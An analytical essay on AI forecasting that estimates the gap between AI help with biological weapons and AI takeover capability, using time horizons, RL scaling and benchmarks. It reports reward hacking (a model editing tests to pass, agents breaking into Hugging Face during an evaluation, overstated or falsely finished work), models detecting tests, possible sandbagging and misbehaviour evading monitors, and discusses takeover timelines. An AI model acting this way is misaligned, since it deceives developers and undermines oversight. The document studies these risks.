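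Cheng and colleagues measured a model's chance of solving a problem on the first attempt and its chance of solving it at least once in 1,024 attempts. Training most often raised the first and lowered the second, especially in mathematics. On one puzzle that the original Qwen rarely solved, training raised both, from 3.8% to 9.9% on the first attempt and from 34% to 51% over 1,024. An attacker who can check answers automatically, as in hacking, benefits from many attempts. A novice in a laboratory can't tell which of 1,024 answers is correct, so a better first answer helps them much more.

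Whether the gap shrinks or grows depends on which date moves more. If this training brings takeover capability forward by twelve months and misuse capability forward by four, the gap shrinks by eight months. But misuse capability may already have arrived, for example if the threshold is a large gain for trained biologists. In that case *t*<sub>M</sub> is fixed, and any further speed-up from reinforcement learning can only shorten the gap.

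### Learning to satisfy the grader

Reinforcement learning rewards whatever the grader accepts, which isn't always what the developer wanted. The ICLR blog post *Misalignment Patterns and RL Failure Modes in Frontier LLMs* describes how Claude 3.7 Sonnet edited a file of tests so that they would all pass. Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently named protection against such reward hacking as the most important quality of a training task.

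Scoring rules can make cheating the better choice. Brad Knox, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, and two co-authors examined the scoring in the July 2026 test during which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. An agent that admitted it couldn't solve a problem got the same failing grade as one caught cheating, according to Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face*, which relays reporting by Fortune. Knox thinks this was probably one reason for what the agents did.

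Suppose an agent has a 5% chance of solving a problem honestly and a 20% chance of getting away with cheating. If every failure scores zero, cheating earns four times as much on average. Subtracting a fifth of the reward whenever the grader catches an agent cheating would lower the average for cheating to

0.2 − 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.04,

just below the honest 0.05. A modest penalty can therefore remove the incentive, but only if the grader catches most of the cheating.

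A model may also learn, more generally, to work out what the grader wants and do it. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) at the evaluation organisation Apollo Research tested for this with OpenAI in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that aimed only to improve its abilities, and trained copies of each version on invented documents. For some copies, the documents stated that graders reward finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and for others they stated the reverse. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to be honest.

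| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when documents said graders reward finishing | Broke the promise when documents said graders reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The difference between the two columns grew from 16 percentage points to 78. Højmark and colleagues also found that the model's tendency to follow graders rose in aggregate over 14 coding tests, though the strength of the trend varied by test. These versions of o3 had received no safety training, so the results don't describe the model that OpenAI released. As a side effect, both sets of invented documents made the earlier version more honest. Still, the study is good evidence that training for ability alone can make a model prioritize its grader over its developer's wishes.

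According to Financiarul, after Anthropic repeatedly rewarded a model for exploiting known loopholes, the model became more likely to break rules in new simulations. In one cyber exercise, it attacked systems outside its assignment to get the correct answers.

Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes a milder version in ordinary use, based mainly on one researcher's experience with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. The models oversold their work, stopped early while claiming to have finished, and often cheated on very hard tasks. The essay attributes this mainly to poor rewards on tasks that are hard to check. It suggests that models could learn to pursue the appearance of success over longer and longer periods, eventually by tampering with the people and systems that judge them, which could lead to a takeover. It gives about a 70% chance that this specific behaviour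 will be greatly reduced within a year, but expects similar problems to last longer where even experts struggle to judge the work.

Recent models differ widely in how often they cheat. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports results from security company Gray Swan's tracker, where OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both cheated 4.1% of the time. If the low figures reflect how the models behave in real use, heavy reinforcement learning doesn't have to produce a model that cheats often.

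Reward hacking could also delay misuse by novices. Redwood Research thinks models are improving faster at making their work look good than at doing it well, especially where the work is hard to check. Novices have trouble checking laboratory advice, and those in Active Site's trial struggled with plausible but wrong answers. A trained biologist would spot more of the errors, so the delay would be shorter for experts.

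### Models that recognise a test

A low cheating rate may partly mean that a model has recognised the test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a quick experiment, which peralice calls very tentative, on a task that tempts models to cheat. When an added sentence said that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring how agents behave, Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while that of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, barely changed, from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 had looked almost perfectly honest on most of peralice's other tests until a closer reading showed that it had misdescribed some of its solutions.

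OpenAI says that each generation of its models is better at detecting tests, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). But recognising a test doesn't always make a model behave better. Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how well six OpenAI models respected warnings in a test and in similar cases from real use. The models mentioned in their reasoning that they were being tested in 57% to 84% of the test cases and 5% to 24% of the real ones. All six did worse on the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points.

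This seems to have happened because many models misjudged the purpose of the test. When a model correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, it succeeded 61.3% of the time. When it thought the aim was to resist malicious instructions hidden in the text, it succeeded 22.8% of the time. Hsu and Arnesen caution that the match between test cases and real cases is only approximate. In both their result and peralice's, models acted on a guess about what the tester wanted, so test scores can be misleadingly high or low.

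Developers can't stop cheating just by penalising every sign of it they see. ICLR Blogposts describes research on coding tasks in which penalising the misbehaviour a monitor detected led to subtler misbehaviour that the monitor missed.

Greater willingness to break rules doesn't change *t*<sub>T</sub>, the date of takeover capability, but it could shorten the time between that date and the first serious attempt. Test awareness could let a model underperform on purpose when it is tested for dangerous abilities.

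### The dispute over goal-directedness

*AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety* argues that reinforcement learning is dangerous in itself. According to the paper, a model trained only to predict text imitates human writers and has no incentive to plan far ahead or deceive strategically, whereas reinforcement learning rewards final results, which favours planning and gives a model an incentive to exceed human ability. It also makes the model's written reasoning less trustworthy, because the training rewards any text that leads to a good result, whether or not the text reflects how the model reached it.

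The usual reply is that a very capable system must be able to pursue goals, however its developers trained it. A model that can complete a month of research, for example, must be able to pursue an aim for a month. Comparing a weak model trained without reinforcement learning to a strong model trained with it therefore mixes a difference in capability with a difference in training. If the two models were equally capable, both would have to be good at pursuing goals.

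A commenter on *AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety* goes further and prefers a model trained by reinforcement learning to an equally capable model that is a stronger text predictor, because the first would do more of its reasoning in words that people can read, while the second would do more of it internally. Someone replies in the same discussion that holding capability fixed is a mistake, because the first priority should be to avoid building systems above a dangerous level of capability.

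Part of the disagreement comes from two meanings of "goal-directed". A system might be able to pursue whatever goal its current task sets, or it might have one goal of its own that it pursues everywhere. Great ability clearly requires the first, but it's much less clear that it requires the second. Some people think the first tends to turn into the second, since an agent whose aims keep changing undoes its own work and would gain from settling on one.

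Højmark and colleagues' experiments provide some evidence on this but don't settle it. The later versions of o3 had both more reinforcement learning and, presumably, more ability, so comparing the versions can't separate the effects of the two. The experiments on gpt-oss-120b, a downloadable OpenAI model, separate them better because they compare the ordinary model with a copy that had been through training that rewarded cheating. The invented documents shifted the ordinary model's behaviour towards the grader's supposed preference by 33 percentage points, and the copy's by 86. Two models with the same starting point can therefore end up with very different inclinations, depending on what their training rewarded. This is evidence against the idea that ability alone determines how a model behaves, but following a grader is very different from having one fixed goal. Højmark and colleagues say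 that a model may seek reward in some situations and not in others.

Holding capability fixed makes sense when dating *t*<sub>T</sub>, because the definition leaves out motive. The objection is stronger for a company deciding whether to scale up the training, since doing so changes how capable its next model will be.

### When the extra growth runs out

Reinforcement learning at first used a tiny share of developers' computing power, so they could scale it up greatly without spending much more in total. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI used ten times as much computing power on it for o3 as for o1, which came out four months earlier. Growth this fast can't continue for long once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of a developer's computing power.

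Suppose that reinforcement learning starts at 1% of the computing used for pretraining and grows tenfold every six months, while pretraining stays the same:

| Months | Reinforcement learning | Total, with pretraining = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 1.01 |
| 6 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| 12 | 1 | 2 |
| 18 | 10 | 11 |

In the first year, a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning only doubles total training computing. The next tenfold increase, over the following six months, multiplies the total by 5.5. Epoch AI estimates that total training computing grows about fourfold a year, or twofold in six months, which is too slow for the last row. If pretraining also grows fourfold a year, reinforcement learning takes about 17 months to catch up instead of 12, and then slows in the same way. Its growth falls from a hundredfold a year to fourfold, or from two tenfold steps a year to 0.6. If its benefits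 depend on the number of tenfold steps, the yearly benefit shrinks by about 70%.

Time horizons grew about threefold a year before 2024 and about tenfold a year afterwards. One explanation is that reinforcement learning was catching up with pretraining, in which case growth should return to the older rate in 2026 or 2027. Two years of doubling every three and a half months instead of every seven would leave horizons about ten times longer than they would otherwise have been. Models would keep this gain, equivalent to two extra years of progress at the old rate, even after growth slowed.

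The slowdown would greatly affect *t*<sub>T</sub>. Going from a 16-hour horizon to a 160-hour one takes about 3.3 doublings, which is 13 months if horizons double every four months and 23 months if they double every seven. But the size of the catch-up is uncertain, because some of the fast growth in 2024 probably came from METR's scale rather than the training.

In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Ord uses OpenAI's published charts to make a more pessimistic case. On a mathematics competition, 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised o1's score from about 33% to 66%, while letting the model think for 100 times as long raised it from about 20% to 80%. By that measure, matching the gain from longer thinking would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. Ord estimates that a jump as large as that from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take a million times as much. In October 2025 he expected at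 most one more cheap tenfold increase in reinforcement learning, after which most gains would have to come from spending more each time a model is used.

Epoch AI replied that these estimates rest on a few points read from charts whose scales OpenAI had removed. Better training methods can also change the slope, and one study at a much smaller scale more than doubled it. Epoch AI accepts that long tasks will be expensive at first but estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls five- to tenfold a year. At the fastest rate, a task that costs $50,000 when a model first manages it could cost $500 two years later. Cost matters for the gap because a small group of attackers may not be able to pay what a company can.

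Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fitted S-shaped curves to the gains in experiments totaling more than 400,000 GPU-hours. Such curves eventually level off for any given method and set of tasks. Cheng and colleagues found that the accuracy of these curves in predicting later results depended on the subject and the mix of training problems, so extrapolating from them is risky.

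Analysts disagree about whether better tasks could restart fast growth. Kourabi and Patel (2026), of SemiAnalysis, wrote in January that major gains were coming from scaling up reinforcement learning. Redwood Research thinks a big jump from better environments is unlikely, despite the argument that companies have so far trained on poor ones. Each company's growth is limited by the world's supply of AI computing as well as by its own budget. Epoch AI points out that the leading developers have increased their computing faster than that supply has grown by taking a larger share of it, which they can't do indefinitely.

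If the catch-up argument were a complete explanation, the slowdown should have been visible by now. An xAI chart from July 2025 suggested that Grok 4 had already used as much computing for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, and Ord thought the other leading companies weren't far behind. But Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, kept METR's trend at about four months per doubling, and METR's review found that progress at Anthropic had sped up since October 2025. Better methods and AI help with research may have made up for slower growth in computing. There is weaker evidence of a slowdown in reliability, as agents at OpenAI improved much less on the length of task they complete 80% of the time.

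If reinforcement learning slows down, growth in time horizons will probably slow more than growth in written test scores, because those scores depend more on pretraining. Takeover capability would then come later. Misuse capability would also come later if it requires an agent that can work alone for a long time, but not if a trained biologist needs only good advice.

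## Putting both trends on one scale and estimating the gap

Training can change misuse capability and takeover capability by different amounts, so estimating the gap means comparing two trends measured in different units. By the spring of 2026, the best score on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) was a little over 50%, and the longest time horizon on METR's chart was at least 16 hours. Because only the VCT score has a ceiling, the two trends would look different on a graph even if the underlying abilities grew at the same rate.

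### Why the raw curves can't be compared

A fair comparison needs an interval scale, where one more unit always means the same increase, as one more degree does on a thermometer. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that AI has no such scale. Someone who gets six answers out of ten on a maths test isn't 50% better at maths than someone who gets four. Ratings based on head-to-head wins, like those in chess, predict who will win but measure nothing else. In indexes that combine many benchmarks, as in IQ, the spacing between scores comes from the assumptions of a statistical model.

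Hours look like a more solid measure, but equal multiples of task length aren't equally hard steps for an AI either. Nguyen and Fithian found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

The two shapes can even come from a single ability, because a steady rise makes a time horizon grow exponentially but moves a test score along an S-curve. Suppose a model's horizon starts at one hour and doubles every four months, and that the same ability raises its score on a test with the slope METR usually finds, about 0.6 per doubling:

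| Years | Time horizon | Score on a test that starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 hour | 50% |
| 1 | 8 hours | 86% |
| 2 | 64 hours | 97% |
| 3 | 512 hours | 99.5% |

Autonomy seems to take off while knowledge stalls, although only one ability is growing, and at a constant rate.

### Dates when AI passed people

Comparing dates avoids part of this problem. Stretching an axis changes the shape of a line but not when it crosses another line, so the date when AI first outscored specialists is the same on any scale.

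Written tests have an expert baseline, but time horizons have no equivalent because METR measures tasks by how long they take people. Comparing the two trends therefore requires choosing a task length to count as the human mark, such as an hour or a working day. Time horizons on METR's chart passed one hour with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and eight hours with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The table counts the months from each written milestone to those two dates, taking "early" as January and "mid" as June. A minus sign means the time-horizon milestone came first.

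| Models first outscored experts on | Date | Months until a one-hour horizon | Months until an eight-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's general biology questions | early 2024 | 13 | 25 |
| AISI's troubleshooting questions | mid-2024 | 8 | 20 |
| the VCT (average expert) | December 2024 | 2 | 14 |
| AISI's questions with photographs | mid-2025 | −4 | 8 |

Knowledge came first in seven of the eight comparisons, which supports premise 3 as a claim about order. But the size of the lead ranges from about two years to below zero, depending entirely on the choice of milestones. There is also no reason to think that beating the average virologist is as large a step towards a weapon as completing an eight-hour software task is towards a takeover.

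### Turning test scores into task lengths

A more ambitious fix is to estimate AI time horizons on written tests. In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), METR did this for nine existing benchmarks, including GPQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions that are hard even for people with PhDs in other fields. Two experts had estimated how long each question would take, and METR used the average as the question's length.

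METR then fitted its usual curve, with an allowance for guessing:

*P* = *c* + (1 − *c*) / (1 + e<sup>−β log<sub>2</sub>(*h*/*t*)</sup>)

Here *c* is the chance of guessing the right answer (25% with four options), *t* and *h* are still the question's length and the model's horizon, and β is the slope, now measured per doubling of length. For benchmarks with only a published overall score, METR assumed the slope of 0.6 from its software tasks and searched for the horizon that would produce that score.

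For example, suppose every question on a four-option test takes an expert 30 minutes. A model that scores 70% would have a horizon of about 48 minutes, one that scores 90% about 4.3 hours, and one that scores 95% about 10.5 hours. Going from 90% to 95% more than doubles the horizon, so a few mistakes in the answer key could change the result a lot.

By mid-2025, the best models had time horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes on science questions, mathematics contests and programming, and those horizons were doubling every two to six months. On METR's own software suite, the horizon was about 100 minutes and was doubling about every four months. Scientific knowledge therefore had no obvious lead over software work when both were measured in human time. This suggests that much of the early contrast between quiz scores and performance on hour-long tasks came from comparing short tasks with long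 ones.

Other skills were much further behind. When models had to operate a computer through its screen or a web browser, their horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter, though the horizons grew at about the same rate. Tesla's self-driving system, which METR measured by the distance between a driver's interventions, doubled its horizon only about every 20 months. METR notes that when AI can automate a whole field will probably depend on the last skills to improve. The same may be true of a takeover, in which case the software horizon alone would make a takeover look closer than it is.

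Weak models did worse on the GPQA questions that take people longer, as METR's method requires. The strongest models did almost as well on long questions as on short ones, so METR couldn't robustly measure their time horizons. The conversion from test scores to time horizons therefore fails when models approach the top score, which is also when written tests stop being informative.

The VCT isn't saturated, so the conversion might work better there. METR hasn't tried it, although it listed ProtocolQA, the laboratory protocol test, among possible future experiments. METR defines a task's length as the expected time until somebody succeeds, so a question counts as longer if most people get it wrong. If a virologist takes half an hour on a VCT question and 22% of answers are right, the question counts as a task of about two and a quarter hours. Ignoring guessing, a rough conversion then gives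 a horizon of about 1.7 hours for o3, which scored 43.8%, and about 2.7 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored about 54%.

The half hour is a guess, but it affects only the levels, not the growth. Practical virology grew by about 0.7 doublings in 14 months if the slope is 0.6, or about 1.6 if the slope is 0.25, the lowest that METR considers meaningful. On METR's software tasks, the longest horizon rose from two hours in April 2025 to at least 16 in April 2026, which is at least three doublings in 12 months. So on this scale autonomy grew faster than practical virology, and may have overtaken it.

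That conclusion shouldn't carry much weight, because time is an odd measure of knowledge. A virologist who can't answer a question after half an hour may be no closer after ten hours. METR also warns that benchmark tasks tend to be easy to check, and so easy to improve on through reinforcement learning, which would overstate progress in every subject it examined.

### One general ability or several

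If one underlying ability drives every score, the two trends should rise together. Epoch AI looked for such an ability in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that accounts for as much of the difference between models as possible. It then finds a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that accounts for as much of the remaining difference as possible.

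The first sum accounted for about half of the variation. Every benchmark had a positive weight, and the weights were fairly even, with 0.30 for GPQA and 0.23 for SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering. A model that is good at science questions therefore tends to be good at software too.

The second sum was only just larger than random data would produce. It gave high positive weights to agent benchmarks, including a simulated office and tasks on a computer desktop, and negative weights to vision and very hard mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all Claude models, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI. Epoch AI calls it "Claudiness". It could measure a separate agentic skill or just reflect what Anthropic chose to train for.

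Epoch AI describes two worlds that would both produce these results. In a "deep" world, models have one ability, and improving it makes them better at everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and rise together because developers pay to improve all of them at once. Epoch AI considers the second sum weak evidence for the contingent world.

If ability is deep, misuse capability and takeover capability are two points on one line. The gap is then the distance between them divided by the speed of progress, and the only way to widen it would be to slow down. If ability is contingent, a developer could hold back biology while improving agents, or the other way round, and the gap would depend on companies' choices as much as on anything technical.

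The first sum leaves half of the variation unexplained, which is a reason for caution about the deep view. Epoch AI also compared how 17 benchmarks rank the same models. The correlations between their rankings look stronger, with a median of 0.73, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The median was 0.79 between benchmarks of the same kind and 0.68 between different kinds, such as mathematics and coding. But Epoch AI warns that a wide range of release dates inflates these figures, because almost any test will rank a model from 2025 above one from 2019. Testing whether knowledge and autonomy rise together requires comparing models of the same date, and among those the two can diverge. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored about the same on short biology tasks but differently on LatchBio's long ones.

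Other studies disagree on the number of abilities. According to the *ADELE technical blog*, Burnell and colleagues (2023) found three factors in language models' scores, while Ilić (2023) found only one. The blog attributes such conflicts partly to test sets that cover too few abilities. Epoch AI combines dozens of benchmarks into a single index and has checked how well it predicts METR's time horizons. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, chrisg777 notes that individual benchmarks predicted the horizons less well than the index did, explaining a median of 62% of the variation. This is thin support for a general ability, because each benchmark shared at most 13 models with METR's data.

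In August 2026, another group of researchers rebuilt the index with four skills instead of one and put groups of people on the same scales. Models had already passed every group on scientific knowledge, including committees of experts. On agentic work, the best models were just reaching the level of a skilled generalist and were on trend to match committees of experts by mid-2027. Knowledge therefore seems to be several years ahead.

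However, the researchers had scores for only 6% of the possible pairs of test-taker and benchmark, and had to add assumptions to get a single answer from the model. In four of their ten runs, the model's estimate of people's agentic skill was much lower, which would mean that AI soon passes every group. The estimates of human skill at agentic work rest on a handful of measurements. The researchers also think their result for science reflects wide recall more than the ability to do research, a familiar problem with written biology tests.

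None of these analyses includes the VCT or any similar test among its most influential benchmarks. They provide evidence about science questions and software agents, so applying their results to weapons-relevant expertise requires a further assumption.

### From doubling times to dates

Since no common scale holds up, the most practical approach is to date the two capabilities separately. For takeover capability, the usual method is to pick a time horizon that a takeover would need and extend the trend with the formula introduced earlier:

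months to the threshold = doubling time × log<sub>2</sub>(threshold horizon / present horizon)

METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 puts the time horizon at 12 hours in February 2026. A working month is about 167 hours, or 13.9 times as long, so the horizon has to double 3.8 times to reach it (log<sub>2</sub>(13.9) = 3.8). At four months per doubling, that takes about 15 months, until May 2027. At seven months per doubling, the rate over METR's whole series, it takes about 27 months, until spring 2028.

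A working year of 2,000 hours is 167 times the starting point, or 7.4 doublings. Reaching it takes about 30 months at the faster rate and 52 at the slower one.

| Threshold | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 167 hours (a working month) | May 2027 | spring 2028 |
| 2,000 hours (a working year) | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |

The dates are three years apart, even though the calculations start from the same model. Nobody knows which threshold is right, or whether a single task length is the right kind of threshold, because the answer depends on how much access the AI already has.

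The starting point is also uncertain, since the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. With a four-month doubling time, the lower end puts the 167-hour threshold in October 2027, and the upper end puts it in July 2026, which has already passed. ErnestScribbler's check also suggests the dates are uncertain, since horizons that are wrong by a factor of 2.3 would move every date by nearly five months at the faster rate and more than eight at the slower one.

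A takeover might allow only one attempt, so a 50% chance of success may also be too low a standard. Time horizons at 80% success have been four to eleven times shorter than at 50%, so requiring 80% would add 8 to 14 months at the faster rate.

Data from real work give later dates. The success rates that OpenAI reported for its researchers' tasks imply a 50% horizon of roughly 2.2 hours in October 2026, doubling about every five months. At that rate, the horizon would reach 167 hours in spring 2029 and 2,000 hours in late 2030. Naam thinks reliability on real tasks is improving much more slowly than METR's trend, which would make the dates later still. But OpenAI's hours are those of people who know the project well, so an hour on its scale represents more work than an hour on METR's. A takeover that takes a month on METR's scale might take only about a week on OpenAI's, which would bring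 the date forward by about ten months.

The formula also assumes a constant doubling time. If AI speeds up AI research, each doubling could take less time than the one before. If the first doubling took four months and each later one took 10% less time than the one before it, the 2,000-hour threshold would move from mid-2028 to late 2027. The 167-hour threshold would come only two months earlier, because it is fewer doublings away. If reinforcement learning has already produced its easiest gains, doublings would take longer and both thresholds would come later.

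### Does a longer project need a longer horizon?

The difference between 167 and 2,000 hours may matter less than it seems, because very long projects are usually easier to split up than short ones. METR defines a task as a coherent piece of work that people can't trivially split up, so it counts a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

Ajeya Cotra develops this point on her blog, Planned Obsolescence (2026). Several people can't usefully split an hour-long bug fix, but they can split a month-long project, and people nearly always divide work that takes years. If long projects are bundles of shorter tasks, agents that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might make steady progress on projects of any size, with some agents managing others.

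Cotra doesn't expect this to work completely. Dividing a six-month project into parts that workers can do without seeing the whole might take two months. She also describes a colleague's suggestion that difficulty is better measured by the time a large team needs than by the time one person needs. If so, horizons measured in one person's time could soon start growing faster than exponentially.

If 80 hours were enough for a takeover, the formula would put the threshold at January 2027 at the faster rate and September 2027 at the slower one. A takeover would probably be harder to divide among agents than a software project, because a mistake by any one agent could expose the others. Running many break-ins at once, however, is easy to divide.

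### How earlier forecasts have done

In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the best 50% horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with an 80% chance that it would be below 40. The old trend implied a little under 20 hours, but she went higher in case the recent, faster trend continued. In February, Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours. Of the 19 software tasks in METR's suite that take people more than eight hours, it solved 14 at least some of the time.

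Cotra concluded that her forecast was much too low and guessed that horizons would pass 100 hours by the end of 2026, which would require a doubling time of about 3.3 months from February. METR's suite can't confirm this because it no longer gives reliable results for models this strong. Her first forecast was wrong about the level within weeks, even though she knew the data well. This is a reason to be somewhat suspicious of the formula's slower dates, but one early miss doesn't show that the faster ones are right.

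A forecaster writing in 2025, soon after OpenAI released GPT-5, had used time horizons to date help with biological weapons. The forecast separated basic help, such as expert guidance on known methods, from advanced help with novel research:

| Kind of help | Forecast date | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic help for experts | already passed | better written plans, but no laboratory trial |
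| Basic help for novices | late 2025 | no clear gain in the laboratory from mid-2025 models; newer ones untested |
| Advanced help for experts | late 2026 | not confirmed |
| Advanced help for novices | early 2028 | still to come |

The forecaster used METR's chart to estimate when AI could give experts advanced help. GPT-5 had a 50% time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025. With a doubling time of four months, the forecaster expected the 50% horizon to reach eight hours by about April 2026. Reaching eight hours at 80% would take roughly two more doublings, until December 2026, and the forecaster thought it reasonable that such a model could substantially help experts with novel research.

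The first part came true early, with Opus 4.6 in February, partly because METR changed its tasks. The larger suite raised GPT-5's horizon to 3 hours 34 minutes, and repeating the calculation from there gives eight hours around the end of 2025. The second part was also on course. Claude Mythos Preview had an 80% horizon of about four hours in April 2026, so one more doubling by December would be enough.

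The biological part is harder to judge because nobody has tested the link between software and biology that it depends on. GPT-5.6 Sol reproduced only about half of the results in BixBench3, and the judges in Anthropic's trial with PhD-level biologists considered no plan fully viable. So a correct forecast of the time horizon does little to confirm the forecast of weapons help.

The forecaster in the last row expected artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work, in 2028, and expected novel help for novices to arrive shortly before it. On that view, there would be little gap between the most demanding kind of misuse and something close to takeover capability.

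### How the misuse date changes the gap

The date of misuse capability varies at least as much as the date of takeover capability. Each entry in the table is one of the four dates in the formula minus one of five possible values of *t*<sub>M</sub>, in months. A negative entry means that takeover capability comes first.

| Possible date of misuse capability | May 2027 (167 h, fast) | April 2028 (167 h, slow) | July 2028 (2,000 h, fast) | June 2030 (2,000 h, slow) |
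|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025, when Anthropic could no longer clearly rule out serious help from Claude Opus 4 | 24 | 35 | 38 | 61 |
| April 2026, a large gain in written plans by trained biologists | 13 | 24 | 27 | 50 |
| December 2026, the forecast of novel help for experts | 5 | 16 | 19 | 42 |
| February 2028, the forecast of novel help for novices | −9 | 2 | 5 | 28 |
| After 2030, a 10-point gain for novices in the laboratory | below −43 | below −32 | below −29 | below −6 |

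The estimated gap ranges from below −3.5 years to 5 years, and even the most defensible rows differ by a lot. Misuse capability is defined as material help for a small group, which need not consist entirely of novices, so the April 2026 row probably fits the definition better than the last two. That row gives a gap of about one to four years, but the estimate depends on counting better plans on paper as real help, which nobody has tested.

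The last row relies on shaky forecasts of a repeat laboratory trial, but its negative figures could make sense for some kinds of takeover. An AI that took control through computer networks, or by already running the institutions people depend on, wouldn't need to teach anybody to grow cells. A negative gap would make less sense if the takeover depended on a virus, since the AI would have to solve the laboratory problem itself.

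The table also treats the rows and columns as independent, which they aren't. A faster trend would probably bring both dates forward, so the extreme corners are less likely than the middle.

### When the gap could shrink to months

The cleanest case is the one in which misuse needs an agent that works alone for a long time. Both dates then come from the same formula, and subtracting one from the other removes the present horizon:

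*G* = doubling time × log<sub>2</sub>(takeover threshold / misuse threshold)

The gap depends only on the ratio of the two thresholds, so errors in the level of METR's estimates cancel out. If a takeover needs a 2,000-hour horizon and the weapons work needs 167 hours, the gap is 3.6 doublings, or about 14 months at the faster rate and 25 at the slower. If a takeover needs only twice the horizon that the weapons work does, the gap is one doubling, or four to seven months. If the two thresholds are equal, there is no gap.

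A person who directs the weapons work lowers the misuse threshold and so lengthens the gap, while companies that give AI systems more access lower the takeover threshold and shorten it.

Faster doubling shrinks the gap whatever the ratio is. At two months per doubling, even the 14-month gap falls to about seven months. This possibility has alarmed some forecasters since METR reported in November 2026 that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, now expects rapid self-improvement by AI in 2027 after all.

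Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, sees a reasonable chance that within six months a disaster will kill very large numbers of people or the government will be overthrown. He puts mass death and loss of control in the same short period, which leaves little room for a gap between them. thezvi's *Quickly, There's No Time* reports that Christiano considers an AI takeover possible within 6 to 12 months, or between May and November 2027. That is 13 to 19 months after the misuse date of April 2026 and 5 to 11 months after December 2026.

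These are the most alarmed views available. Mother Jones calls Christiano's timing an outlier and says that even people who worry about AI takeover mostly think it is a few years away. thezvi puts the chance of AI that can fully automate AI research in 2027 at a little under 50%, and thinks a loss of human control that year is realistic but unlikely. He also suggests that some forecasters failed to update earlier and are now overreacting.

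The November results on judgement give another reason for doubt. Newsroom America describes the central question as how far progress on tasks that a program can check carries over to work where success is harder to measure. A takeover and a novel weapons project both involve more of this harder-to-measure work. If weak judgement delays both by the same number of doublings, both dates move later and the gap hardly changes. If it delays takeover more, because a weapons project has a person to supply the judgement, the gap grows, and the doubling time for software would be a poor guide to its length.
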